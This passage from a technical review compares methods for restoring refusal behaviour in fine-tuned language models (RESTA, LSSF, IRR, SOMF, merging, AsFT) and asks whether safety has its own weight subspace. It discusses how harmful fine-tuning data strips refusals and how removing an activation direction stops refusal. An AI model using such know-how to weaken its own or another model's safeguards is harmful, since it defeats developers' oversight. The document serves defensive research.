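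The calculation starts with 128 harmful questions, each paired with the aligned model's own refusal. The aligned model processes these texts, and LSSF records what goes into and comes out of each weight matrix $W$. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix $X$, the outputs are $Z=WX$. LSSF puts the columns of $Z$ on a common scale, giving $\tilde Z$, and then applies singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple patterns ordered by strength:

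$$\tilde Z\approx U S V^{\top}$$

The columns of $U$ are directions in the space of outputs. The singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_n$, on the diagonal of $S$, measure how strong each direction is.

LSSF then decides how many directions to keep, a number called the rank. It converts the singular values into shares and adds up their entropy:

$$p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2},\qquad H_r=-\sum_{i=1}^{r}p_i\log p_i$$

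The rank is the smallest $r$ for which $H_r/H_n$ exceeds a threshold $\eta$. Suppose three directions have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the total strength. The first two hold 90% of the strength but only 71% of the entropy, so a threshold of 0.7 keeps two directions and a threshold of 0.9 keeps all three. A dominant direction makes up a smaller share of the entropy than of the strength, so this rule keeps more weak directions than the same threshold applied to strength would. The rank is set separately for each matrix. In one layer of Llama 3.1, the proportion of directions kept at a threshold of 0.9 differed by more than 30% between two matrices.

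Finally, LSSF projects the safety vector onto the chosen directions and adds the result to the fine-tuned model. Projecting the vector (3, 4) onto the first axis, for example, gives (3, 0). If $v_W$ is the part of the safety vector that belongs to matrix $W$, and $U_r$ holds the first $r$ directions, then

$$W_{\text{new}}=W_{\text{fine-tuned}}+U_r A^2 U_r^{\top}v_W$$

Here $A$ is a diagonal matrix of weights that fall from $\alpha_1$ for the strongest direction to 1 for the weakest one kept. Each weight is applied twice, so setting $\alpha_1$ to 1.5 multiplies the strongest direction by 2.25. LSSF therefore discards part of the vector but can move the model further than RESTA along the directions it keeps.

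This calculation doesn't compare harmful requests with harmless ones, so the strongest directions during a refusal could also carry grammar, politeness or anything else the model uses to write a sentence. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that the skill-damaging part of the vector falls outside the chosen directions. But they assume that this part has no effect on safety and infer that it can't be prominent in the outputs, which is close to assuming the result. Ponkshe and colleagues dispute that safety occupies a separate set of directions. The case for LSSF therefore depends on its test results.

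### What LSSF achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested three tasks: sorting the Yahoo questions, sorting AG's News articles into four topics, and answering medical questions in Chinese. They used LoRA for the two sorting tasks and full fine-tuning for the medical one. Each cell gives the skill score followed by the refusal rate on AdvBench. The skill score for the sorting tasks is accuracy. For the medical task it is BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer.

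| Model and task | Fine-tuned | RESTA | Lisa | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | 0.86, 4% | 0.69, 51% | 0.80, 96% | 0.85, 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Yahoo | 0.63, 4% | 0.25, 33% | 0.45, 89% | 0.64, 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 0.44, 11% | 0.18, 91% | 0.21, 94% | 0.42, 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news | 0.91, 9% | 0.92, 99% | 0.90, 99% | 0.92, 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Yahoo | 0.68, 20% | 0.63, 94% | 0.67, 98% | 0.68, 100% |
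| Qwen2.5 7B, medicine | 0.44, 21% | 0.34, 99% | 0.31, 99% | 0.42, 99% |

LSSF reduced skill by at most 0.02 and raised the refusal rate to at least 99% in every row. Lisa is a training method that alternates between safety data and task data and penalises the model for drifting. It restored safety about as well on Qwen but reduced skill a good deal on Llama and on medicine. A simpler baseline, mixing 500 safety examples into the fine-tuning data, preserved skill and did fairly well on AdvBench, but the resulting models refused at most 34% of the questions in CATQA, compared with at least 93% for models treated with LSSF.

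For these tests, Zhou and colleagues mixed 500 harmful examples into the training data, which explains why the refusal rates started so low. They took these examples from the same public collection as the harmful data for the unaligned copy and the questions for the filter. The damage should therefore resemble the safety vector more closely than it would after fine-tuning on harmless data, which ought to help both RESTA and LSSF. In another test, on the Yahoo task, LSSF's results barely changed as the number of harmful examples rose to 25,000.

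Their refusal rates also need careful interpretation because the judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3, labels an answer safe or unsafe and doesn't check whether the model declined. A vague or garbled answer would count as a refusal, and even the unrepaired models were counted as refusing about half of the HarmfulQA questions. Like Bhardwaj and colleagues, they did not test for excessive refusal.

On the 3B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, LSSF gave refusal rates of 93% to 100% on three sets of harmful questions, with accuracy close to that of the 7B model. LSSF therefore still restores refusals at other sizes, but these runs don't show that the filter preserves the skill, because they include no comparison with RESTA and no scores from before the repair.

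A separate experiment better isolates the filter's effect. Extra safety training had damaged Llama 3.1 8B's other abilities. Zhou and colleagues took the weight change from that training, filtered it, and added only the filtered part to the original aligned model.

| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench refusals | BBH | IFEval | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original aligned model | 87% | 68.3 | 81.7 | 82.8 |
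| Extra safety training, all weights | 98% | 20.0 | 35.0 | 81.0 |
| Only the filtered part of that change | 98% | 68.5 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
| Extra safety training, LoRA | 99% | 31.4 | 45.8 | 82.6 |
| Only the filtered part of that change | 99% | 68.2 | 82.4 | 83.8 |

Filtering the change kept all of the added safety and removed all of the damage. The unfiltered rows are the safety-trained models themselves, so they required no choice of coefficient, and a bad choice can't explain the difference. DARE, which drops changes at random, worked much less well. It barely changed the BBH scores and raised IFEval by only about 11 points. The filtering result is the strongest evidence that a safety vector can be separated from at least some of its side effects, though it comes from one model and one set of safety data.

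### Did RESTA get a fair test?

The comparison on fine-tuned models is less reliable because Zhou and colleagues tested LSSF over a range of values for both its settings but do not report trying more than one coefficient for RESTA. They added RESTA's vector with a coefficient of 1, twice the value that Bhardwaj and colleagues used.

A smaller coefficient would probably have preserved more of Llama's accuracy, but its effect on refusals is harder to guess. The judge would have counted most nonsense as safe, so a refusal rate of 33% means that the repaired model was still giving intelligible harmful answers. The vector may have been too weak to stop them, in which case halving it would have let more through. Or it may have changed the weights so much that it damaged the model's ability to refuse along with its other abilities.

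As LSSF's threshold $\eta$ approaches 1, the projection keeps nearly the whole vector, and with the direction weights set to 1 the method becomes plain addition with a coefficient of 1. Zhou and colleagues report that in their medical test, thresholds above 0.8 brought the refusal rate close to 100% with only a slight loss in BLEU. Yet plain addition cut Llama's BLEU score from 0.44 to 0.18. Either the small part of the vector that the filter removes causes most of that loss, or the two procedures differed in some other way, such as the DARE step that they applied with RESTA. Running LSSF with the filter off would show which, but they don't report such a run.

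Other teams' results suggest that how much skill a model loses with RESTA depends heavily on how people apply it. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) tested RESTA on four models fine-tuned with LoRA on grade-school mathematics and on medical research questions. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 4 points in mathematics, from 78.2 to 74.2, and its harmful-response rate fell from 28.3% to 11.9%. Qwen2.5 7B lost almost 21 points, from 77.0 to 56.3, and its harmful-response rate fell only from 22.1% to 18.3%. Zhou and colleagues found the reverse, so neither model family is inherently harder for RESTA.

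The losses look larger as a share of what the models had gained from fine-tuning. Across the eight combinations of model and task, RESTA removed between 52% and 92% of the gain. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' own tests, it removed about a fifth of the gain for LoRA models and almost none for fully fine-tuned ones. Such a large gap probably reflects differences in settings as well as in models.

*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the fairest comparison. It plots skill against safety for RESTA at a range of strengths. On fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, the first gains in safety came with almost no loss of skill. Skill then declined as safety approached the original model's level, especially in code and Chinese. Restoring all of the lost safety with RESTA therefore involves some loss of skill, whatever the coefficient.

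### Four ways to edit the same weights

Other repair methods differ mainly in what they change, as a made-up example with three weights shows. All figures are changes relative to the aligned model.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from fine-tuning | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Safety vector | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| RESTA: add half the vector | +0.1 | −0.25 | +0.45 |
| Safety Arithmetic: add half of the largest entry only | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
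| IRR: undo changes that oppose the vector | 0 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Merging: halve every fine-tuning change | +0.15 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

RESTA changes every weight. Safety Arithmetic leaves weights 2 and 3 alone because the vector's entries there are small, and IRR leaves them alone because those entries have the same sign as the fine-tuning change. Merging doesn't use a safety vector and shrinks useful and harmful changes alike.

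### Keeping only the largest entries

In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) started from a harm vector, which is a safety vector with its sign reversed. They kept the 10% of entries with the largest magnitude, set the rest to zero, and subtracted a multiple of the result from the model they wanted to repair. They chose 10% because keeping more lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

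Hazra and colleagues tested the aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the mathematics model WizardMath 7B, and two Llama 2 family models specialised in mathematics and code. They trained their unaligned copy on all the questions in one of their five test sets, so the averages below cover only the other four: AdvBench, DangerousQA, HarmfulQA and HEx-PHI. GPT-4 was the judge.

| Model | Harmful-response rate before | Whole vector subtracted | Largest 10% subtracted |
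|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, aligned | 23.7% | 24.1% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B, aligned | 56.1% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| Llama 2 mathematics | 47.5% | 32.6% | 22.4% |
| WizardMath | 74.1% | 50.6% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 code | 80.3% | 53.0% | 54.6% |

Trimming helped a lot on three of the models and made almost no difference on the other two. Surprisingly, subtracting the whole vector achieved nothing on the aligned models, but subtracting a tenth of its entries worked. Hazra and colleagues did not search for the best settings, so part of the contrast may come from the multiple of the vector they used.

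The second stage of Safety Arithmetic shifts the model's internal activations during text generation. With both stages, the averages for the three specialised models fell to 34%, 15% and 50%.

The skill scores come from models that had gone through both stages. WizardMath's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 82.0% to 81.0%, and the Llama 2 mathematics model's fell from 25.6% to 24.7%. For the aligned models, MMLU fell by one or two points, and the weight edit alone gave nearly the same MMLU score as the full method. Trimming thus keeps the loss of skill small, but WizardMath and the code model still answered about half of the harmful questions after the weight edit.

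Hazra and colleagues also checked for excessive refusal, which most work on filtering omits. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama 2's refusal rate fell from 17.8% to 8.7% after both stages, and the rates for all three specialised models also fell. Only Mistral's rate rose, from 5.2% to 5.7%. If the method just made models refuse more often, these rates would have risen.

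The paper describes the framework as training-free. Like RESTA, though, it depends on a copy that someone has to fine-tune.

### Undoing selected fine-tuning changes

Wu and colleagues' method, IRR (identify, remove and recalibrate), uses the safety vector as a guide and doesn't add it to a model.

Let $\delta_i$ be the fine-tuning change to weight $i$ and $v_i$ the safety vector's entry for the same weight. IRR first lists every weight for which

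$$\delta_i\,v_i\le 0$$

These are the weights where fine-tuning moved against the direction of safety, or where either the fine-tuning change or the safety vector is zero. Many of these conflicts are harmless, so IRR ranks them by how strongly the aligned model's refusals depend on each weight. It estimates this dependence from the average squared gradient over a set of harmful questions with safe answers, which approximates the Fisher information. It then resets a chosen percentage of the highest-ranked weights to their values in the aligned model.

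Some of the weights IRR resets will have mattered for the new task, so its last step adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, using a formula from network pruning. The formula needs the curvature of the loss, which IRR estimates from examples of the task.

The main tests used Llama 2 7B with full fine-tuning. The table averages results over five kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to trick a model into not refusing. The skill tests are a grade-school mathematics test, the programming test HumanEval and a Chinese version of MMLU.

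| Model and measure | Fine-tuned | RESTA | IRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: safe answers to harmful questions | 80.1% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Mathematics: safe answers to jailbreaks | 35.3% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Mathematics: skill | 43.1 | 41.9 | 42.9 |
| Code: safe answers to harmful questions | 70.0% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Code: safe answers to jailbreaks | 27.4% | 78.6% | 81.1% |
| Code: skill | 19.0 | 14.9 | 19.0 |
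| Chinese: safe answers to harmful questions | 90.1% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Chinese: safe answers to jailbreaks | 56.2% | 88.9% | 85.3% |
| Chinese: skill | 36.9 | 33.0 | 37.1 |

RESTA and IRR restored about the same amount of safety, though RESTA did better on jailbreaks for the Chinese model. IRR lost almost no skill, while RESTA lost about 4 points on code and Chinese. The Chinese results seem to contain a copying error, because the two methods have identical scores, to two decimal places, on all three sets of harmful questions that make up the average.

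Wu and colleagues then left out one part of IRR at a time. Choosing the weights at random reduced skill much more for the same safety, and so did ignoring the signs and using only the importance ranking. Leaving out the recalibration did relatively little harm. The sign comparison therefore accounts for much of IRR's benefit. It also takes the least computation, since it needs only the safety vector and a subtraction.

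IRR still did better than RESTA when Wu and colleagues used LoRA or a new safety vector, or mixed 1,000 harmful examples into the mathematics data. It also did better on Llama 3 8B, where resetting between 1% and 5% of the candidate weights was enough. On Llama 2, the results in the table came from resetting 60% for mathematics, 10% for code and 80% for Chinese. A user would have to find the right percentage for each model by testing, as with RESTA's coefficient.

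IRR runs quickly once its inputs are ready. Repairing a 7-billion-weight LoRA model with 64 task examples took about 68 seconds, compared with more than an hour and a half to fine-tune it. But IRR needs the unaligned copy, gradients from the aligned model and some of the task data. Someone who has downloaded a finished model may not have the task data, although as few as eight examples gave similar results.

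### Learning which changes to undo

In SOMF, which Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, introduced, training decides which fine-tuning changes to keep. The repaired model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_A+m\odot\delta$$

where $m$ is a mask with one entry for each weight. An entry of 1 keeps the fine-tuning change and an entry of 0 restores the aligned value. One version of SOMF uses only zeros and ones, and the other also allows values in between.

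Yi and colleagues learn the mask with direct preference optimization on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Gradient training can't adjust values that must be either 0 or 1, so they use a smooth approximation during training. In practice this is safety training, though they describe it as realignment without safety fine-tuning. The mask has as many adjustable values as the task vector, and they train it with the same method they used to align the models in the first place.

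The experiments used TinyLlama 1.1B and a 7-billion-parameter chat model, neither of which was initially safe. Both received safety training and were then fine-tuned on Chinese, Hindi, English, code and mathematics, with LoRA for the larger model and full fine-tuning for TinyLlama. GPT-3.5 compared each model's answers to harmful questions with those of the same model before safety training. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so zero means the model is no safer than it was before safety training.

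| Test and fine-tuning method | Aligned | Fine-tuned | RESTA | SOMF, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATQA, LoRA | 76 | 37 | 52 | 70 and 77 |
| BeaverTails, LoRA | 53 | 8 | 9 | 28 and 34 |
| CATQA, full | 34 | 20 | 39 | 47 and 44 |
| BeaverTails, full | 47 | 29 | 46 | 39 and 44 |

The last row differs from the published one, which lists 44 for RESTA and 46 for the better version of SOMF. The scores for the five individual tasks show that the paper swapped these two averages. SOMF was therefore clearly safer than RESTA in the LoRA tests. After full fine-tuning, SOMF was somewhat safer on CATQA, but RESTA was slightly safer on BeaverTails.

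SOMF preserved skill better than RESTA. RESTA lowered the fully fine-tuned mathematics model's accuracy from 15.1% to 2.9%, almost back to the aligned model's 1.3%, while both versions of SOMF kept it above 15%. The Hindi model's score fell from 39.9 to 33.2 with RESTA but was 40.4 with SOMF. On the other fully fine-tuned models, the two methods scored within about 4 points of each other. All of these models are weak, and Yi and colleagues tested none with more than 7 billion weights.

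The mask also compares well with ordinary safety retraining on skill. Retraining the LoRA code model with direct preference optimization cut its HumanEval score from 12.8 to 2.7, while SOMF kept it at 12.3. However, retraining produced the safer model in three of four comparisons. For example, the mathematics model's BeaverTails score reached 17 with retraining and only 5 with SOMF.

A mask can also repair several models at once. Yi and colleagues merged the Chinese, Hindi, English and mathematics models using four merging methods, and learned one mask for all four task vectors. The merged models scored between 33 and 57 on CATQA without the mask and between 70 and 83 with it. No skill score fell by more than 4 points.

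### Merging with the original aligned model

The simplest alternative needs no safety data, no unaligned copy and no training beyond the original fine-tune. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, take a weighted average of the fine-tuned model and the aligned model it came from:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\theta_A+\lambda\,(\theta_A+\delta)=\theta_A+\lambda\,\delta$$

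Merging is therefore the same as scaling down the fine-tuning change. If fine-tuning added a useful change $\delta_{\text{task}}$ and removed an amount $c$ of the safety vector $v$, as RESTA's account assumes, the merged model has

$$\theta_A+\lambda\,\delta_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,c\,v$$

and the useful part shrinks exactly as much as the damage. This can be a good bargain only because behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights. A model may need only part of the change to learn the task, and it may recover its refusals well before the weights return to their aligned values. The second possibility fits Peng and colleagues' finding that refusals stayed level for some distance from an aligned model.

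Farn and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 3B and 7B). They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on reasoning, medical advice, code and tool use, and averaged each result over three runs, which few papers on this subject do. Merging often brought the harmful-response rate on AdvBench close to the aligned model's while task performance stayed the same or improved. It reduced the loss of safety from fine-tuning at every model size. For Llama 3 8B, it also restored most of the instruction-following that fine-tuning had weakened.

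They chose $\lambda$ from nine values between 0.1 and 0.9 using only performance on held-out task data. A user could do the same without any harmful test questions, but this procedure doesn't ensure that the chosen value is safe. They compared merging only with dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of limiting change during training. Neither restored much safety, and the comparison doesn't show how merging would compare with a safety vector.

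Djuhera and colleagues compared their method, SafeMERGE, which repairs only some layers, with baselines that included merging with the original model. For each layer, SafeMERGE projects the fine-tuning change onto the directions in the difference between the aligned and base models, then measures the cosine similarity between the change before and after projection. If the similarity falls below a threshold, SafeMERGE mixes the layer with the same layer of a separate safety-trained model.

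The table gives accuracy on grade-school mathematics, followed by the harmful-response rate on a test called DirectHarm.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Merged with original | Safety data added in training | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.7, 5.0% | 27.4, 27.8% | 25.9, 9.5% | 26.0, 7.5% | 27.0, 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8, 11.3% | 78.2, 28.3% | 77.1, 13.5% | 77.4, 12.5% | 78.5, 8.8% |
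| Qwen2 7B | 58.4, 18.2% | 70.1, 25.3% | 69.3, 17.4% | 72.7, 13.7% | 72.9, 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6, 14.2% | 77.0, 22.1% | 65.7, 17.7% | 77.8, 12.5% | 78.4, 10.1% |

Merging with the original kept more mathematical skill than RESTA on all four models. Its harmful-response rate was slightly higher than RESTA's on the two Llama models and slightly lower on the two Qwen models. That is a strong result for a method that needs no further training. Its worst result was on Qwen2.5 7B, which lost half of the 22 points it had gained from fine-tuning.

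SafeMERGE did best overall, and on three of the models it gave a lower harmful-response rate than the original model had. It adds new safety training from the second model, while merging with the original adds none. Djuhera and colleagues trained the second model on up to 2,500 examples and kept the version with the lowest harmful-response rate. The same second model can be reused for every fine-tune of the same original. They describe SafeMERGE as free of retraining, but the second model has to be trained first.

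They also appear to have chosen the similarity threshold by looking at the results. The best value was 0.65 for Qwen2, 0.7 for Llama 2 and 0.75 for Llama 3.1, and their example of the best trade-off uses the same mathematics and DirectHarm tests as the main comparison. However, the method of choosing layers does matter. When they selected layers by how far the weights had moved instead of the direction they moved in, Llama 3.1's accuracy dropped to 42.1% and its harmful-response rate fell only to 17.4%.

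Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data came second to SafeMERGE on most of these measures. Zhou and colleagues got much worse results from the same approach, probably because their training data also contained harmful examples. Someone who controls the fine-tuning and trusts the data may therefore have little need for a filtered vector.

Djuhera and colleagues conclude that all the repairs they tested preserve general ability, because IFEval and MMLU scores stayed within about two points of the originals. The MMLU result for Llama 2 is weak evidence, though, because the model scored only 23.6% before any fine-tuning, which is no better than guessing. Hazra and colleagues measured 46.9% for the same model.

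## Does safety have its own direction in the weights?

Adding a safety vector can restore refusals without side effects only if safety can change separately from skill. Let $S(\theta)$ measure how reliably a model with weights $\theta$ refuses harmful requests, and let $K(\theta)$ measure its skill at its task. For a small edit,

$$S(\theta+\lambda v)\approx S(\theta)+\lambda\,v\cdot\nabla S,\qquad K(\theta+\lambda v)\approx K(\theta)+\lambda\,v\cdot\nabla K$$

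where $\nabla S$ and $\nabla K$ are the directions in which each measure rises fastest. For an ideal safety vector, $v\cdot\nabla S$ is large and $v\cdot\nabla K$ is zero.

Some researchers assume that a small, fixed set of directions, called a safety subspace, controls safety and nothing else. Filters such as LSSF need something close to such a subspace, because they keep the part of a vector that lies along chosen directions and discard the rest. Plain addition works without one, as long as a single vector, at some coefficient, helps safety much more than it hurts skill.

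These directions can lie in weight space or activation space. A direction in weight space is a list of changes to the weights, such as a task vector. A direction in activation space is a pattern in the activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it processes text. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, changing the matrix by $\Delta W$ changes the layer's output by $\Delta W x$. The same weight change can therefore alter the output for some inputs and not others, and very different weight changes can have the same effect on the activations.

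### The case for a separate direction

Safety seems to depend on a small part of a model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Boyi Wei and colleagues that altering a particular 3% of an aligned model's weights destroyed its safety, while altering a random 3% had a negligible effect. Jain and colleagues found that three kinds of safety training each changed the weights very little. The change steered unsafe inputs into the null space of certain layers, the set of inputs that a matrix turns into zero.

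Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, offer evidence that safety can be repaired without reducing a model's skill. They fine-tuned aligned models on grade-school mathematics mixed with 100 harmful examples, then trained them for a few more steps on a single harmful request paired with a refusal.

| Model | Harmful-response rate: aligned → fine-tuned → repaired | Mathematics: fine-tuned → repaired |
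|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% → 93.6% → 0.0% | 84.7 → 84.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% → 97.0% → 17.3% | 51.2 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% → 96.4% → 10.0% | 80.3 → 80.2 |

Zhang and colleagues explain this by looking at the gradient of the safety example, the direction in which training on it moves the weights. A few directions account for most of the gradient, and these point almost opposite to the gradient of harmful examples. However, they calculated a new gradient for each damaged model, so their results show that each model can be made safe again with little training, not that one stored vector would work for all of them.

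Whether safety has its own direction may also depend on how developers train it. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares the directions of safety training with the main directions of the model's own weights, and reports a similarity typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Safety added with LoRA may therefore be easier to separate than the safety of a released chatbot, whose developer has usually trained all the weights.

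Several defences assume that safety has its own direction in the weights. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) freezes the weight components that matter most when the model processes harmful prompts, and trains only the least important ones. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints* (2026) allows only weight changes that barely alter the model's outputs on harmful prompts, and constrains the activations as well. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that an aligned model contains two distinct directions, one aligned and one harmful.

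Most of this evidence shows that safety depends on few directions, but it doesn't rule out that those directions also affect other behavior. Wei and colleagues also found that freezing the sensitive weights during fine-tuning did not preserve safety, so changes elsewhere in the model can undermine it.

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) describes a position between the two sides, in which safety is mixed up with other things in a model's ordinary activations but can be separated once a second network, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites those activations as many more, simpler features. Even if that is right, it would not help anyone who adds a vector directly to the weights.

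### AsFT and the alignment direction

Shuo Yang and colleagues built AsFT on the idea that the aligned-minus-base difference marks a safe direction in weight space. AsFT is a way of fine-tuning, not a repair. It splits each weight change $\Delta W$ into a part along the difference $d$ and a remainder, and penalises the remainder:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\mu\,\lVert (I-C)\,\Delta W\rVert^2,\qquad C=d\,(d^{\top}d)^{-1}d^{\top}$$

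Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $C$ projects a change onto $d$, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Two measurements led them to this design. First, aligned models stayed safe much farther along $d$ than along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The distance was about 13 times as great for Llama 2 7B, 44 times for Qwen2 7B and 67 times for Gemma 2 9B. They call this a narrow safety basin. Second, when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on between 10 and 500 harmful examples, the resulting change was almost at right angles to $d$, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006.

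AsFT worked well in the paper's tests. The table shows the results of LoRA fine-tuning on news classification with 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Each cell gives the harmful-response rate followed by accuracy. Safe LoRA, an earlier method, projects the weight changes onto the alignment direction after training.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.6%, 84.3 | 5.6%, 81.2 | 4.0%, 84.3 |
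| Llama 3 8B | 73.6%, 90.3 | 26.4%, 87.8 | 15.2%, 92.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 49.2%, 90.3 | 8.4%, 85.5 | 5.2%, 87.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.0%, 88.3 | 8.4%, 84.7 | 6.0%, 86.6 |

These results do not establish that $d$ controls safety. If safety barely changes along a direction, moving in that direction does little harm but also gives little control over safety. Harmful fine-tuning optimizes for weight changes that produce harmful answers, so a short move in its direction is unsurprisingly enough to produce them.

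Two unrelated changes to the weights might also have a cosine of 0.0006. If harmful fine-tuning reversed alignment, the cosine would be close to −1. Yang and colleagues consider 0.0006 meaningful because random directions gave a higher value, 0.0085. But two random directions among 7 billion weights should typically have a cosine nearer 0.00001, and the paper does not explain why its random value is so much higher.

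The near-zero cosine also means that AsFT might work even if $d$ is not special. If $d$ is one long vector, more than 99.999% of a harmful update (by squared length) is orthogonal to it. The penalty then applies to almost the entire update and mainly keeps the model close to its aligned weights, much as merging with the aligned model does. Replacing $d$ with a random vector would give nearly the same penalty, but Yang and colleagues do not report that control. If $d$ is a whole weight matrix, the formula as printed would penalise nothing when the matrix is square and of full rank, because its columns span every direction.

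They did test the opposite penalty, which restricts movement along $d$ and leaves all other directions unrestricted. The harmful-response rate stayed high at every penalty strength. That fits their theory, but penalizing any direction that the update hardly uses would have the same result.

Given this measurement, a safety vector made from an unaligned copy should be almost at right angles to the aligned-minus-base difference, because it is the reverse of a short harmful fine-tune. Yet adding either one has made Llama 2 models safer, so restoring safety does not seem to require one particular direction.

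### Four tests for a safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one. They ran three experiments on weights and one on activations.

They began with a weight difference that should contain safety, usually the aligned-minus-base difference. For each weight matrix, singular value decomposition ranks the directions of this difference by size. Let the columns of $U_k$ be the $k$ leading directions, and let $\Delta$ be the change from a later fine-tune. The projection $P=U_kU_k^{\top}$ gives two edited models:

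$$W_{\text{keep}}=W_A+P\Delta,\qquad W_{\text{remove}}=W_A+(I-P)\Delta$$

One projection keeps only the part of the fine-tune that lies along the leading alignment directions, and another removes that part. The controls used randomly chosen directions from the weight difference that the alignment directions come from, and directions from a random matrix.

The researchers fine-tuned each aligned model once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful answers, then compared the resulting weight updates. For both updates, the share of squared length that fell within the chosen directions rose in line with the number of directions, whichever directions they chose. If the leading directions were specific to safety, they should have contained a larger share of the harmful update than of the mathematics update.

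The leading directions did have more influence on behaviour. The table, calculated from the team's published scores, shows how much of the full effect of fine-tuning remained when they kept a quarter of the directions. The harm score is GPT-4o-mini's grade, from 1 to 5, for answers on AdvBench.

| Model | Gain in mathematics: leading, random | Rise in harm score: leading, random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43%, 21% | 46%, 20% |
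| Qwen2.5 3B | 27%, 18% | 35%, 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0%, 14% | 32%, 17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35%, 13% | 39%, 24% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40%, 30% | 36%, 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions strengthen useful and harmful training alike. They see them as directions in which any training has a large effect, not as safety directions. On Llama 2 7B, however, the leading directions kept over three times as much of the harm as random directions did, but only a third more of the gain in mathematics. The comparison is coarse, because one point of accuracy is a tenth of that model's gain, but it suggests that these directions may still have some link to safety.

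**Removing the leading directions.** They next trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, which is closer to what a company offering fine-tuning might face. Removing the leading alignment directions lowered both harm and mathematical skill. This was slightly worse than removing random directions, because it lowered skill faster and harm at about the same rate.

This is a problem for RESTA's account, in which fine-tuning damages safety by moving the weights backwards along a safety vector. If the damage lay along the leading alignment directions, removing those directions should have reduced harm more than skill. The damage could still lie along a vector made from an unaligned copy of the model, but they did not test such a vector.

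**Comparing the updates.** A safety subspace might exist outside the leading alignment directions, so they also compared the updates with one another. For two updates, let $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ hold the leading directions that make up a chosen share of each one, numbering $k_V$ and $k_W$. Their measure, mode subspace overlap, is

$$\text{MSO}=\frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top}Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}$$

where the numerator adds up the squares of all the entries. It is 1 when one set of directions contains the other, and 0 when the two sets are at right angles. Random sets in $d$ dimensions score $\max(k_V,k_W)/d$ on average, so a score means little without that baseline. Two planes that cross at right angles in three-dimensional space score 0.5, for example, which is below the random average of 0.67.

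Every pair of weight updates overlapped more than chance would predict. The alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model, though they should have been if safety had its own subspace, because they push safety in opposite directions. In the main comparison, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. That may be partly because both were short fine-tunes from the same aligned model with the same settings, whereas alignment was a much longer process run by someone else.

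Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the comparison with base models that they had safety-tuned themselves, which removes some of that difference. The safety update was closer to the mathematics update than to the harmful one. But their safety tuning had not worked very well. It lowered the harm score of Llama 2 7B from 4.27 to 3.54 on the 1-to-5 scale, while Meta's aligned version scored 1.74. The resulting weight update is therefore poorly suited to finding a safety subspace.

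Finally, they recorded activations for 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections. The two harmful sets were not consistently more similar to each other than to the mathematics prompts. However, the similarity measure compares the directions in which activations vary most, so it could miss one weak direction that separates harmful from harmless requests.

Other researchers have found directions in models' activations that affect refusal. Removing one can stop a model refusing, and adding it can make the model refuse harmless requests. Ponkshe and colleagues accept this finding but say it shows only local control, in one model at particular layers. The finding does not show that the direction concerns only safety or that it survives further fine-tuning.

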